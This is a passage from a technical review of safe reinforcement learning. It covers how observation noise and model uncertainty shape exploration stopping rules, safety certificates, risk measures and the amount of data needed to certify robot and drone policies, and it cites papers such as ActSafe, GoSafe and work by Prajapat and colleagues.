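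Because exploration stops early, it can miss policies that are only just safe. If the walkway robot slips on 2% of crossings, it needs roughly 2,500 crossings to certify that making two a day is safe. If the true rate were 2.5%, two crossings a day would still be safe, with a risk of 4.94%, but the robot would need roughly 650,000 crossings to show it. For this reason, guarantees about how far exploration gets usually apply only to policies that stay some distance below the budget. ActSafe's reachable safe set, for example, uses a limit of $d - \epsilon$.

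Vignola and colleagues build the threshold into the choice of policy. In each episode their agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that passes the safety test and also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_n(x_t,a_t)\|\right] \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G\,T\,\beta_n} ,$$

where the expectation is taken under the mean model and $G$ is the largest reward or cost per step. If the policy with the highest reward already passes through uncertain enough states, the condition changes nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward to get information. Once no safe policy satisfies the condition, the agent stops exploring and keeps the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

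Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes. With high probability, the final policy's reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best among policies that stay below the budget by a margin slightly larger than $\varepsilon + \Delta_\zeta$. The comparison covers only policies that the agent could reach from a starting policy through a continuous series of policies with the same margin.

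The proven threshold is tiny. For runs of 100 steps with $G = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.5$ and $\beta_n = 6.5$, the total uncertainty over the run would have to fall below 0.0004. In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues tried different thresholds instead. On the pendulum task, their agent found a near-optimal policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for a fixed three or five episodes before pursuing reward. A higher threshold could also speed up learning, although the guaranteed accuracy is then lower. This evidence comes from one simulated task with five seeds, but it supports the idea that an agent needn't explore while its best policy already provides enough information.

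### Averaging the noise out

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) deals with noise by repeating each experiment. The paper considers systems that move continuously under random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The strength of the disturbances is unknown and may vary from place to place, so the agent has to learn how the noise behaves as well as how the system responds to its controls.

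The agent runs each control plan $Q$ times from the same starting distribution. It uses the results to estimate the distribution of the drone's position at a given time, and hence the probability that the drone is in the safe region. A regression similar to a Gaussian process extends these estimates to similar plans. The agent then picks the most uncertain plan among those it can certify. A certified plan must keep the drone in the safe region with high probability and must also return it to where a new run can start. Exploration ends when the largest uncertainty among certified plans falls below a threshold $\eta$.

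At that point, with high probability, the errors in the estimated distributions and safety probabilities are at most a constant times $\eta$. The agent can therefore learn the noise distribution to any desired accuracy, but the path of any single flight remains random.

If the system is smooth enough, guaranteeing this accuracy requires a number of plans proportional to $\eta^{-3}$ and, for each plan, a number of flights proportional to the cube of the number of plans. The total number of flights is proportional to $\eta^{-12}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving $\eta$ multiplies it by about 4,000. Nearly all of these flights repeat a plan that has already been flown. One flight per plan would be enough if neither the starting point nor the motion were random.

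Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a square arena, with random disturbances that were strongest around one spot. They let the agent explore for 1,000 rounds at each allowed failure probability (10%, 30% and 50%) and for 1,000 rounds with no limit. Under stricter limits, the agent explored a smaller range of plans. Exploration was most restricted around plans whose safety probability was close to the limit, because the agent can certify those only if its estimates are very accurate. The walkway robot has the same difficulty when the true slip rate is 2.5%.

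When the learned model predicted the safety of plans from across the whole range, its mean squared error was 0.70 with the 10% limit and 0.002 without it, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Most of that difference comes from plans the agent was never allowed to try, so repeating the certified plans more often would not have reduced the error much.

### Where noise enters the sample bounds

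Proofs that exploration ends after a certain number of visits usually bound the total information the agent can collect, then convert that into a bound on uncertainty. The conversion introduces a factor that depends on the noise.

Suppose the agent only visits inputs where the variance $v$ is still at least $e^2$, and let $s_0^2$ be the largest prior variance. Because $x/\ln(1+x)$ increases with $x$, every variance between 0 and $s_0^2$ satisfies

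$$v \;\le\; F \,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{v}{s^2}\right), \qquad F = \frac{s_0^2}{\ln(1+s_0^2/s^2)} .$$

The logarithm is twice the information gain of the visit. Adding up $n$ visits gives $n e^2$ or more on the left and at most $2F\gamma_n$ on the right, where $\gamma_n$ is again the maximum information gain. So

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n} \le \frac{2F}{e^2} .$$

Since $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$ for common kernels, the agent must eventually run out of inputs that are uncertain enough to visit.

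The number of episodes that As and colleagues prove sufficient for ActSafe depends on the same $F$, as well as on the run length and the tolerance. With $s_0 = 1$, $F$ is 0.22 for a noise level of 0.1, 0.62 for 0.5, 1.44 for 1 and 4.48 for 2. When the noise is large, $F$ is close to $s^2$, so doubling the noise roughly quadruples $F$.

Learning still takes time when the noise is very small. $F$ approaches zero, but the maximum information gain $\gamma_n$ increases and largely offsets the fall in $F$. ActSafe's bound also includes the width multiplier $\beta_n$, which usually contains $\gamma_n$ too, so the bound eventually gets worse as the noise vanishes. This is a weakness of the proof technique, since one visit per input is enough when there is no noise.

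*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) tunes the settings of a robot's controller. It uses Gaussian processes to model the reward and safety of each setting directly, without a model of the dynamics. The robot can also try settings that haven't been certified as safe, provided it can switch to a backup controller before anything goes wrong. The model's uncertainty follows the same formula as before, so the same conversion applies. If the prior variance is at most 1, the conversion gives a factor of $1/\ln(1+1/s^2)$.

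In GoSafe, however, the noise is in the measurements. The robot's starting state and controller settings fully determine its path, so only the recorded reward and safety values vary between identical runs. A better sensor would therefore reduce this noise, but it could not reduce the effect of wind gusts.

Even so, measurement noise slows the growth of the certified set. GoSafe certifies a new setting $a'$ if some certified setting $a$ has a large enough lower bound $l_n(a)$ on its safety value. Leaving out the terms for different starting states, the condition is

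$$l_n(a) - L\,|a-a'| \ge 0 ,$$

where $L$ limits how fast safety can change with the setting. Suppose a setting keeps the robot 1 metre from an obstacle, $L$ is 2, and the lower bound lies two standard deviations below an estimate that happens to be correct. With an exact measurement, the robot could certify every setting within 0.5 of this one. With the noise in the table above, it can certify settings within 0.05 after one measurement, 0.34 after ten and 0.45 after a hundred.

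A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the slowdown altogether. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of samples that *any* algorithm needs to get within about $\epsilon$ of the best reward. For very smooth dynamics (those that fit the squared exponential kernel), the number is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{q/2},$$

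where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $B$ the assumed limit on the kernel norm of the dynamics and $q$ the number of state coordinates. The proof considers a special case with a single step, in which the next state depends only on the action and the reward is the next state itself. Finding the best action then means finding the highest point of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem with a known lower limit.

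The ratio $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ also determined how often the braking robot had to repeat its test. The paper's algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ times a higher power of the logarithm, so it is close to optimal for very smooth dynamics and further from optimal for rougher ones.

### A tolerance that more data cannot lower

So far, the agent could make the tolerance as small as it liked by collecting more data. In the exploration guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues, the tolerance cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the noise, however much data the agent collects.

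The robot learns in one continuous run, without resets. It starts in a set of states where a known policy keeps it safe indefinitely. The noise has a typical size $\sigma$, which affects how fast the robot learns, and a maximum size $\tilde\eta$ in any one step. The robot must satisfy its safety constraints at every step, for any disturbances up to $\tilde\eta$.

In each round the robot plans a path that is safe and returns to the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the path must also pass through a point where the band of predictions is at least $\epsilon_d$ wide. The robot then follows the plan and records what happens. Its real path differs from the planned one because the model is inexact and disturbances push the robot off course.

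The robot learns something in either case. If it ends up close to the planned path, it collects data near the uncertain point. If it ends up far away, by more than the disturbances can explain, then the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the real path, and the robot has just collected data there. To make this exact, let $L$ limit how much a small difference in state can grow in one step, and let $L_w$ limit how fast the width of the band changes from state to state. If the band were narrower than $\epsilon_c$ all along the real path, the two paths could be at most

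$$(\epsilon_c + \tilde\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k$$

apart during a plan of $H$ steps. Prajapat and colleagues therefore set

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k .$$

With this threshold, every round is certain to produce at least one measurement where the band is at least $\epsilon_c$ wide. Such measurements narrow the band, and the information argument above limits how many there can be. Exploration therefore ends after finitely many rounds.

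They then prove that the robot can certify, up to a short detour inside the safe set, every policy that stays at least $\epsilon$ away from all limits under the true model. As with ActSafe, this covers only policies that connect to the certified ones without a gap. The appendix gives the condition on $\epsilon$. If $L_\pi$ limits how fast a policy's action changes with the state, and $L_h = 1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1}$, the main requirement is

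$$\epsilon > 4\max\{1,L_\pi\}\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^j\Big(\epsilon_d + L_w L_{H-j-1}\,\tilde\eta\Big) .$$

Take $L = 0.8$, $L_w = 0.1$, $L_\pi = 1$ and a plan of ten steps. The formulas then give

$$\epsilon_d \approx 1.65\,\epsilon_c + 0.65\,\tilde\eta, \qquad \epsilon > 43\,\epsilon_c + 25\,\tilde\eta .$$

The designer can make $\epsilon_c$ as small as they like if the robot has enough time, but the second term remains. If a disturbance can move the robot by up to 1 centimetre per step, the guarantee covers only policies that keep at least 25 centimetres away from every obstacle. If small deviations grow from one step to the next ($L > 1$), the second term grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

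The floor comes from imprecise steering. Estimation doesn't impose one, because repeated measurements at a point would average out the noise, so $\epsilon_c$ can be arbitrarily small. Each term with $\tilde\eta$ accounts for disturbances that can move the robot away from its planned position. One such term covers measurements taken beside the planned point, and another covers the difference between a path with disturbances and one without. A separate, usually weaker condition on $\epsilon$ applies when the robot drives to a chosen starting point inside the safe set and arrives only near it.

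Imprecise steering can still leave some model uncertainty. In the example, $\epsilon_d$ cannot fall below $0.65\,\tilde\eta$, so the robot may stop while the band at a point it planned to visit is still that wide. It could learn what happens at that point if it could get there reliably or if someone placed it there.

The formulas limit only what this proof can guarantee. Prajapat and colleagues do not show that every algorithm would have such a lower limit. Their proof also assumes that disturbances could all combine in the worst way. They acknowledge that a hard limit on the noise may be too conservative, and suggest replacing it with a weaker guarantee that holds with a certain probability.

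SageDynX, a version of the algorithm, explores only where the reward depends on doing so. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the difference is small. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, SageDynX stayed much closer to the path of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly than did an agent that explored first and pursued the reward later. Its total error over ten seeds was about a tenth as large. An agent with a task therefore does not have to reduce its uncertainty below the threshold everywhere.

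### Why prediction errors lead an agent to noise

Many reinforcement learning agents explore because their designers add a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states. A common bonus is the prediction error, the distance between the next state the agent predicted and the one that occurred. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) argues that this bonus fails in noisy environments because it doesn't separate the agent's ignorance from the noise.

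Suppose a robot can explore a gravel patch, where the distance it slides when braking varies by 2 metres, or a smooth floor, where it varies by 10 centimetres. Its prior standard deviation for the average slide is 1 metre on both surfaces. It has braked 1,000 times on the gravel and never on the floor.

| | Expected squared prediction error | Information gain from the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel, 1,000 visits | 4.004 | 0.0005 |
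| Smooth floor, no visits | 1.01 | 2.31 |

A robot that follows prediction error keeps returning to the gravel, because its error there can never fall below 4. A robot that follows information gain goes to the smooth floor instead. Returning to the gravel is especially wasteful for an agent that may run only certified policies, because those visits do almost nothing to enlarge the certified set.

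Caron and colleagues point out that a bonus that never fades can also pull the final policy away from the one that earns the most real reward. They prove that a bonus based on information gain shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of how the environment behaves, so the agent ends up pursuing the original reward.

Information gain ignores noise because it subtracts the noise from the total unpredictability of the next state. In the braking example,

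$$\tfrac12\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,(v_n+s^2)\big) - \tfrac12\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,s^2\big) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{v_n}{s^2}\right) = g_n .$$

The first term is the entropy of the next slide, and the second is the entropy it would have if the robot knew the average exactly.

Caron and colleagues instead derive the gain as the fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters, and they describe the uncertainty that remains after the observation as aleatoric. That description doesn't fit the braking example. After one visit, the robot's belief about the average slide still has a variance of 0.20, and further visits remove almost all of it, so the remaining uncertainty is ignorance. The noise is the second term in the formula above.

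ActSafe and the method of Vignola and colleagues choose where to explore using $\sigma_n$, the standard deviation of the agent's belief about $f^*$. $\sigma_n$ also leaves out the noise in the next state, so it shrinks with experience. It differs from information gain when some places are noisier than others. The robot needs about 400 times as many visits to the gravel as to the smooth floor to get $\sigma_n$ equally low in both places, whereas the information gain after many visits is close to $1/(2n)$ in both. The extra visits make sense if the safety test needs equally accurate predictions everywhere.

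### How noise makes models agree

Noise also helps the agent by making similar models predict similar costs, even when a small difference between the models would otherwise decide whether an accident happens.

Suppose one model predicts that the robot will stop after 1.0 metre, another predicts 1.1 metres, and there is an obstacle at 1.05 metres. Without noise, the robot never hits the obstacle under the first model and always hits it under the second. If noise gives the stopping distance a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the collision probabilities are 16% and 84%. With a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, they are 46% and 54%. The noise makes the error in the model matter less, but the robot is still unsafe because both probabilities are far too high.

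Two normal distributions with the same spread overlap more when their means are closer together relative to that spread. If two models predict nearly the same distribution for the next state, the robot will usually end up in the same state under both and face the same future from there. In the other cases it ends up in different states, and the costs can then differ by at most the largest possible cost of the remaining steps.

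This is why the noise level appears in the denominator of ActSafe's distance between policies. As and colleagues bound the extra cost of $\pi$ over $\pi'$ by

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c\Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T\,C_{\max}\min\!\left\{\frac{L_f\,\Delta_t}{\sigma},\,1\right\}\right],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the next state change. The first term covers the direct effect of the actions on the cost, and the second covers their effect on where the agent goes next.

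If a run has ten steps that each cost at most 1, and a change of policy shifts the next state by at most 5 millimetres, the second term comes to 1 with a noise level of 50 centimetres. It comes to 5 with 10 centimetres of noise and 10 with 5 centimetres, which is the largest cost the run could have anyway. With less noise, a new policy has to be closer to a certified one before ActSafe's definition can add it.

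The safety margin $\Delta_\zeta$ of Vignola and colleagues has $\sigma_w$ in its denominator for the same reason. A given gap between the true function and the closest sampled one can change the expected cost more when less noise blurs it. If the noise halves, the agent must either double the margin or find a sample twice as close to the true function.

The proof by Vignola and colleagues depends on the noise being Gaussian. They note that with other kinds of noise they would have to limit how quickly small errors grow, and the number of samples required would then increase exponentially with the length of a run. The guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues, which must hold for every possible disturbance, has this exponential growth whenever $L$ is above 1.

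In the stopping rule of Vignola and colleagues, the harmful and helpful effects of noise nearly cancel out. After a large number $n$ of visits to the same input, the remaining uncertainty is about $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$, and the stopping threshold is also proportional to $\sigma_w$. If $\beta_n$ stays the same, a robot with more noise therefore needs about as many visits as one with less. It learns more slowly but doesn't need to learn as precisely, because models that are hard to distinguish using the data also predict similar expected costs.

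Noise brings the models' predictions closer together when the cost jumps, such as the cost of hitting an obstacle, but does little when the cost or reward changes gradually with position. Prajapat and colleagues derive their lower limit from a one-step problem whose reward changes gradually, so the number of samples there does grow with $\sigma^2$.

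## How do ignorance and noise combine in one safety certificate?

With exact transition probabilities, a robot would need no confidence parameter, but it would still need a budget because noise would cause accidents. A safety certificate has to limit the risk from noise and also account for uncertainty about how large that risk is.

### How risk adds up over a run

Small risks accumulate. If each step has an independent 0.001 chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at some point in 1,000 steps is

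$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\% .$$

To keep the chance of a violation over the whole run at 1%, the agent can accept a chance of only about 0.001% per step. A limit therefore means little unless the designer specifies whether it applies to a step, a run or a year.

In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) call a policy safe if the agent stays in permitted states throughout the run with at least a given probability. They point out that this is stricter than limiting the chance of being in a forbidden state at each moment separately. An agent with a 1% chance of being in a forbidden state at each of 1,000 moments could meet the weaker requirement and still be almost certain to enter one during the run.

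Most reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums over steps, so they can't easily handle the chance of harm anywhere in a run. Paternain and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps. Every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so if the expected number is at most $d$, the chance of any violation is also at most $d$. This limit excludes every unsafe policy, but it can also exclude safe ones. If a robot that falls stays in a forbidden state for 500 steps on average, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps permits a fall in only one run in 50,000. Counting only the first violation, as in the walkway example, avoids this problem.

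Another simple approach is to divide the limit equally among the steps. Mazumdar and colleagues use it to build a starting policy for problems in which an agent must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. For runs of at most $T_{\max}$ steps, they assume that in each risky state the agent knows an action whose chance of leading directly to an unsafe state is at most the limit divided by $T_{\max}$. In their test problem, the limit is 50% and a run has at most five steps, which allows 10% per step. An equal split leaves part of the limit unused when only a few steps are risky, and the actual risk of their starting policy is below 12%. The policies that their algorithm learns later can take more risk where it increases the reward most.

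If a run never ends and the risk per step never falls below some positive number, the agent is certain to violate the constraint eventually. Modares (2022), in *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty*, acknowledges that the risk can become unacceptable over long periods, but relies on controllers generally planning over finite horizons.

### What the limit applies to

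Suppose a robot can take three routes, each with its own chance of damage and its own repair cost.

| Route | Chance of damage | Cost of the damage | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stairs | 4% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Roof | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

A limit of 1 on the expected cost allows all three routes. A 5% limit on the chance of damage rules out the ramp, where damage is frequent but minor. A limit of 50 on the cost in the worst 1% of trips rules out the roof instead. Requiring safety with certainty rules out all three routes.

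Two of these measures have names from finance. The value-at-risk is the cost that a policy exceeds with no more than a chosen probability, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average cost in the tail beyond it. Modares uses value-at-risk for Gaussian noise and conditional value-at-risk for noise with an unknown distribution, where value-at-risk can be intractable to compute. The tail average is never below the value-at-risk, so a policy that meets a limit on the tail average also meets the same limit on the value-at-risk.

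To limit the chance of crossing the boundary to $\varepsilon$ per step, Modares keeps the predicted state at least $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations away from it. With a 5% limit and noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a robot would stay 44 centimetres from a wall. He states the rule for Gaussian noise, for which 16 centimetres would be enough. The longer distance meets the 5% limit for any noise with the same mean and variance.

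Certain safety depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A slip probability of 2% violates it, and so does one of 0.000002%. One slip shows that slips are possible, but a million crossings without a slip still leave an upper bound of about three in a million on the slip probability. So the designer has to assume that the harmful outcome is impossible, for example by setting a maximum size for each disturbance, as Prajapat and colleagues do.

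Gaussian noise has no maximum size. If its standard deviation is 10 centimetres and the robot aims for a spot a metre from the wall, the chance of hitting the wall is about one in $10^{23}$. That chance is negligible but above zero, so no policy in the room is certain to be safe. More generally, Modares points out that guarding against the worst possible noise may be infeasible when its range is infinite, large or unknown.

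### Two probabilities in one certificate

A certificate that allows for both noise and ignorance has the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, the chance of violation is at most $d$", or

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big(\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{violation}) \le d\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability covers the noise in future runs under the true model. The outer probability covers the noise in the data already collected, which may have led to a wrong estimate of that model. If $d$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, the overall chance of a slip on the first day is at most 9.75%, because the chance is up to 5% if the certificate is correct and up to 100% in the 5% of cases where it is wrong.

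The two probabilities have different consequences after the first day. If the certificate is correct, the robot slips on no more than one day in twenty on average, but if it is wrong, the robot's chance of slipping exceeds the budget every day, as does that of every other robot relying on the same data. More data can reduce $\delta$, or let the robot certify more policies at the same $\delta$, but it does not change any policy's true risk.

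Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, put both numbers in a task's specification. One of their tasks requires a policy to satisfy its constraint in at least 85% of episodes, with at least 98% confidence. Mazumdar and colleagues give a guarantee of the same form. Their algorithm adds three times the estimation error to the estimated risk of every action and plans so that the total stays within the limit. With their settings, each policy it computes has at most a 50% chance of entering the unsafe state, with 98% confidence.

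The spread of the noise can also be unknown, and an agent can learn it. Modares treats this as ignorance. He estimates the covariance of the noise from samples and requires the chance limit to hold, at a stated confidence, for every noise distribution consistent with them. However, his formula for the remaining error includes the largest possible size of the noise. He states the formula for Gaussian noise, whose size has no upper bound, so taken literally it gives no guarantee.

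### How much data the walkway robot needs

With a budget of 5%, the robot can cross once a day if $p$ is at most 5%, twice if it is at most 2.53%, and three times if it is at most 1.70%. Certifying a policy at 95% confidence requires the exact upper bound on $p$ to be no higher than the corresponding limit.

If the robot never slips on the rig, it can certify $k$ crossings a day after $n$ practice crossings, where

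$$0.95^{\,n/k} \le 0.05 .$$

This gives the third column of the table. For the last column, we assume that exactly one practice crossing in fifty ends in a slip, and we count crossings in blocks of fifty.

| Crossings per day | Highest slip probability allowed | Practice crossings needed, no slips | Practice crossings needed, 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 200 |
| 2 | 2.53% | 117 | 2,450 |
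| 3 | 1.70% | 176 | never |

A robot with a true slip probability of 2% has a 30% chance of getting through 59 crossings without a slip, a 9% chance of getting through 117, and a 2.9% chance of getting through 176. After 176 crossings without a slip, it would certify three crossings a day as safe, although that policy is unsafe. For any number of practice crossings chosen in advance, the chance of this mistake is at most 5%, and it approaches zero as the number grows.

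The figure of 2,450 crossings corresponds to 49 slips. But the number of slips varies, and if the owner plans exactly 2,450 crossings, the robot has only about a 54% chance of slipping 49 times or fewer. For a 90% chance of certifying two crossings a day, the owner should plan about 7,000.

A simple formula explains why the second daily crossing is so expensive. Let $p_d$ be the highest slip probability that a policy allows and $m = p_d - \hat p$ the margin between it and the estimate. After $n$ crossings, the standard deviation of the estimate is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% bound lies about 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate. The bound is low enough if

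$$1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge 2.7\;\frac{p(1-p)}{m^2} .$$

With $p$ set to its limit of 2.53% and a margin of 0.53 percentage points, this gives about 2,360, close to the exact answer. The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single crossing and accounts for noise. The factor 2.7 reflects how much ignorance is allowed, and it rises to 5.4 for 99% confidence. The margin usually matters most, since halving it quadruples the data needed.

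When the margin is zero, so that the policy is exactly at the budget, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many crossings are recorded. This is because the exact bound falls to or below the true $p$ at most 5% of the time. A designer could raise that chance only by accepting more policies that are slightly over the budget, because data from the two kinds of policy look almost the same.

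The clean-run calculation is more useful for very rare harm. To certify with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per run is at most $d$, an agent needs about $3/d$ runs without a violation. If each run has 1,000 steps, a 1% limit requires 299 clean runs, or 299,000 steps. The robot would need almost three million clean crossings to certify a risk of one in a million per crossing.

### One interval for wind and weight

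In the walkway example, ignorance and noise both concern a single number. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) combines them for machines with continuous positions and speeds. In its main example, random gusts of wind push a drone whose mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather records can show how likely each gust is, but there is no similar evidence for the mass. The method therefore uses probabilities for the wind and requires the controller to work for every mass in the range.

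It first divides the possible positions and speeds into a grid of cells, which become the states of an interval Markov decision process. Each action aims for a target region. The method then takes recorded samples of the noise. If the mass were known, each sample would lead from a given point to a single next state. Because the mass is uncertain and the drone could start anywhere in its cell, each sample leads to a box of possible next states instead. For any cell, the chance that the drone lands in it satisfies

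$$\Pr(\text{box inside cell}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{drone lands in cell}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{box touches cell}) .$$

To estimate the two outer probabilities, the method counts boxes, and then widens the interval to allow for the limited number of samples.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely inside a cell and 750 at least touch it. If each end of the interval may fail with probability 0.001, the formulas put the probability of reaching the cell between about 0.52 and 0.81. With 100,000 gusts in the same proportions, the range is 0.59 to 0.76. More gusts cannot narrow it beyond 0.60 to 0.75, because the remaining width comes from the size of the boxes. Weighing the drone or using a finer grid would make the boxes smaller. Even with the mass known and the smallest possible boxes, the drone would still sometimes miss the cell because the wind varies.

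The method then computes the policy with the highest worst-case chance of reaching the goal safely. Badings and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least $1 - 2\beta LM$, the real drone's chance is at least this high for every mass in the range. Here $\beta$ is the failure probability allowed for each end of an interval, $L$ is the number of cells and $M$ is the number of actions. The product $LM$ can be large, so high confidence requires a small $\beta$, but the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$.

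In the first experiment, the drone must reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. The grid has 480 cells, and the method uses 20,000 noise samples. A second controller uses the same method but assumes a mass of exactly 1 kg. When the true mass was at the edge of the range, the second controller's success probability was lower than guaranteed from 6% of starting states. The robust controller met its guarantee from every starting state, even for masses well outside the range. Badings and colleagues set the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass, so this experiment tests the allowance for ignorance much more than the combination of ignorance and noise.

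Another experiment controls the temperature of five rooms, with random disturbances and radiators whose power may differ by 10% from its nominal value. A single grid for all five rooms would be too large, since even two rooms together exhausted the computer's memory. The method therefore handles each room separately and treats the heat from neighbouring rooms as another unknown within fixed limits. Finer grids gave better guarantees but took longer. The largest took 8 minutes, compared with 5 minutes without the allowance for unknown radiator power. The method applies only to linear systems, and the designer has to supply the range for the drone's mass. The confidence figure does not apply to a drone outside that range, such as one weighing 2 kg.

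### Certificates from sampled runs

An agent can also certify a policy without a model, by running it many times and counting violations. If 59 independent runs end without a violation, the policy's risk is at most 5% with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. But the agent must run the policy before certifying it, which is reasonable on a test rig or in an accurate simulator and dangerous elsewhere.

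Each new policy also needs its own runs. An agent that tests 1,000 policies and keeps one that passes must divide $\delta$ among them, which raises the number of clean runs each policy needs from 59 to 194. A well-calibrated set of models covers all policies at once, so data from a cautious policy can help certify a bolder one.

Belzner and Wirsing use Bayesian model checking to decide how many runs to collect. Like the Bayesian walkway robot, their method starts with equal belief in every possible success probability and updates that belief by counting, here the runs that satisfy or violate the constraint. The confidence is the share of the updated belief that lies above the required success probability. The test stops when the confidence either reaches 98%, and the policy is accepted, or falls to 2%, and the policy is rejected.

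When the required success probability is 85%, the test accepts a policy after 24 runs without a violation, 36 runs with one, or 47 runs with two. Because the test checks repeatedly, a policy with a success probability just under 85% has about a 4.1% chance of acceptance within its first 47 runs, more than double the 2% error rate that Belzner and Wirsing ask for. The robot that updates its bound after every crossing has the same problem. The 98% confidence is a degree of belief, so it doesn't limit how often the test accepts policies that fall short of 85%.

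Their algorithm also uses the confidence during training. It tries only to reduce violations while confidence is below the required level, then gives the reward more weight as confidence rises above it. But it keeps one running count for the whole of training, which includes runs of earlier policies as well as the current one. They therefore test the current policy separately every 1,000 episodes.

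In one of the two simulated tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as it can without coming too close. The share of successful episodes settled just above the required 85%, but training sometimes produced policies that violated the requirement. In the other task, an agent crosses a small grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The agent easily exceeded the required 90%, because the quickest route to the goal also gave the obstacle the least time to hit the agent.

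Belzner and Wirsing compared their rule with one that uses the estimated success rate instead of the confidence. The alternative was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward on the particle task. But the rules also differ in how much weight they give the reward. At a success rate of 90%, the alternative gives it only a third of the weight however many episodes support the estimate, while the confidence rule gives it nearly full weight once there are enough episodes. The comparison therefore can't show that knowing the confidence caused the improvement.

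Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use sampled runs to draw two boundaries around the states from which a trained policy behaves safely. One boundary is for a strict violation limit and the other for a looser limit, both at a chosen confidence. The states between the boundaries are doubtful. A neural network generates more such states, and the agent continues training from them. In simulations, this brought the two limits closer together much more effectively than random actions or random disturbances did.

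The proof assumes that the sampled runs are representative of runs in actual use, much as the walkway robot example assumes that the rig matches the walkway.

### What strict safety costs in data

On the walkway, the amount of data required grows rapidly for policies close to the budget. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) prove that a similar increase in data is unavoidable for any algorithm that must find a nearly optimal policy without violating the constraint. They measure the available slack by the Slater constant $\zeta$, the distance between the limit and the safest policy. The agent learns from a simulator in which it can sample any action in any state, so it does no harm while learning, and the constraint applies only to the policy it returns.

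Holding some of the risk budget in reserve reduces reward more when the safest action leaves little room under the budget. Suppose the budget is 5%, action A has a risk of 4% and earns nothing, and action B has a risk of 6% and earns 1. The robot does best to choose between them by tossing a fair coin each morning, for a risk of exactly 5%. If imperfect knowledge forces it to keep 0.5 percentage points in reserve, it can choose B on only a quarter of days, and its reward halves. If the risks of A and B were 1% and 9%, the same reserve would reduce its reward by only an eighth. With less room, the reserve must be smaller to limit the lost reward, and the data needed grow with the inverse square of the reserve.

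*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) builds hard cases from the same two kinds of choice, one that earns nothing and meets the safety limit with a margin of $\zeta$, and one that earns a reward but violates the limit by $\zeta$.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ and an allowed loss of reward $\epsilon$, the two requirements need about

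$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2} \;\text{ samples if violations up to } \epsilon \text{ are acceptable,} \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2\,\zeta^2} \;\text{ if none are,}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first is no more than an agent needs with no constraint at all. The ratio of the second to the first is the square of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest total a policy could accumulate. If the safest policy is inside the limit by a tenth of that total, strict safety takes about 100 times as much data, and at a hundredth it takes 10,000 times as much. Vaswani and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithms.

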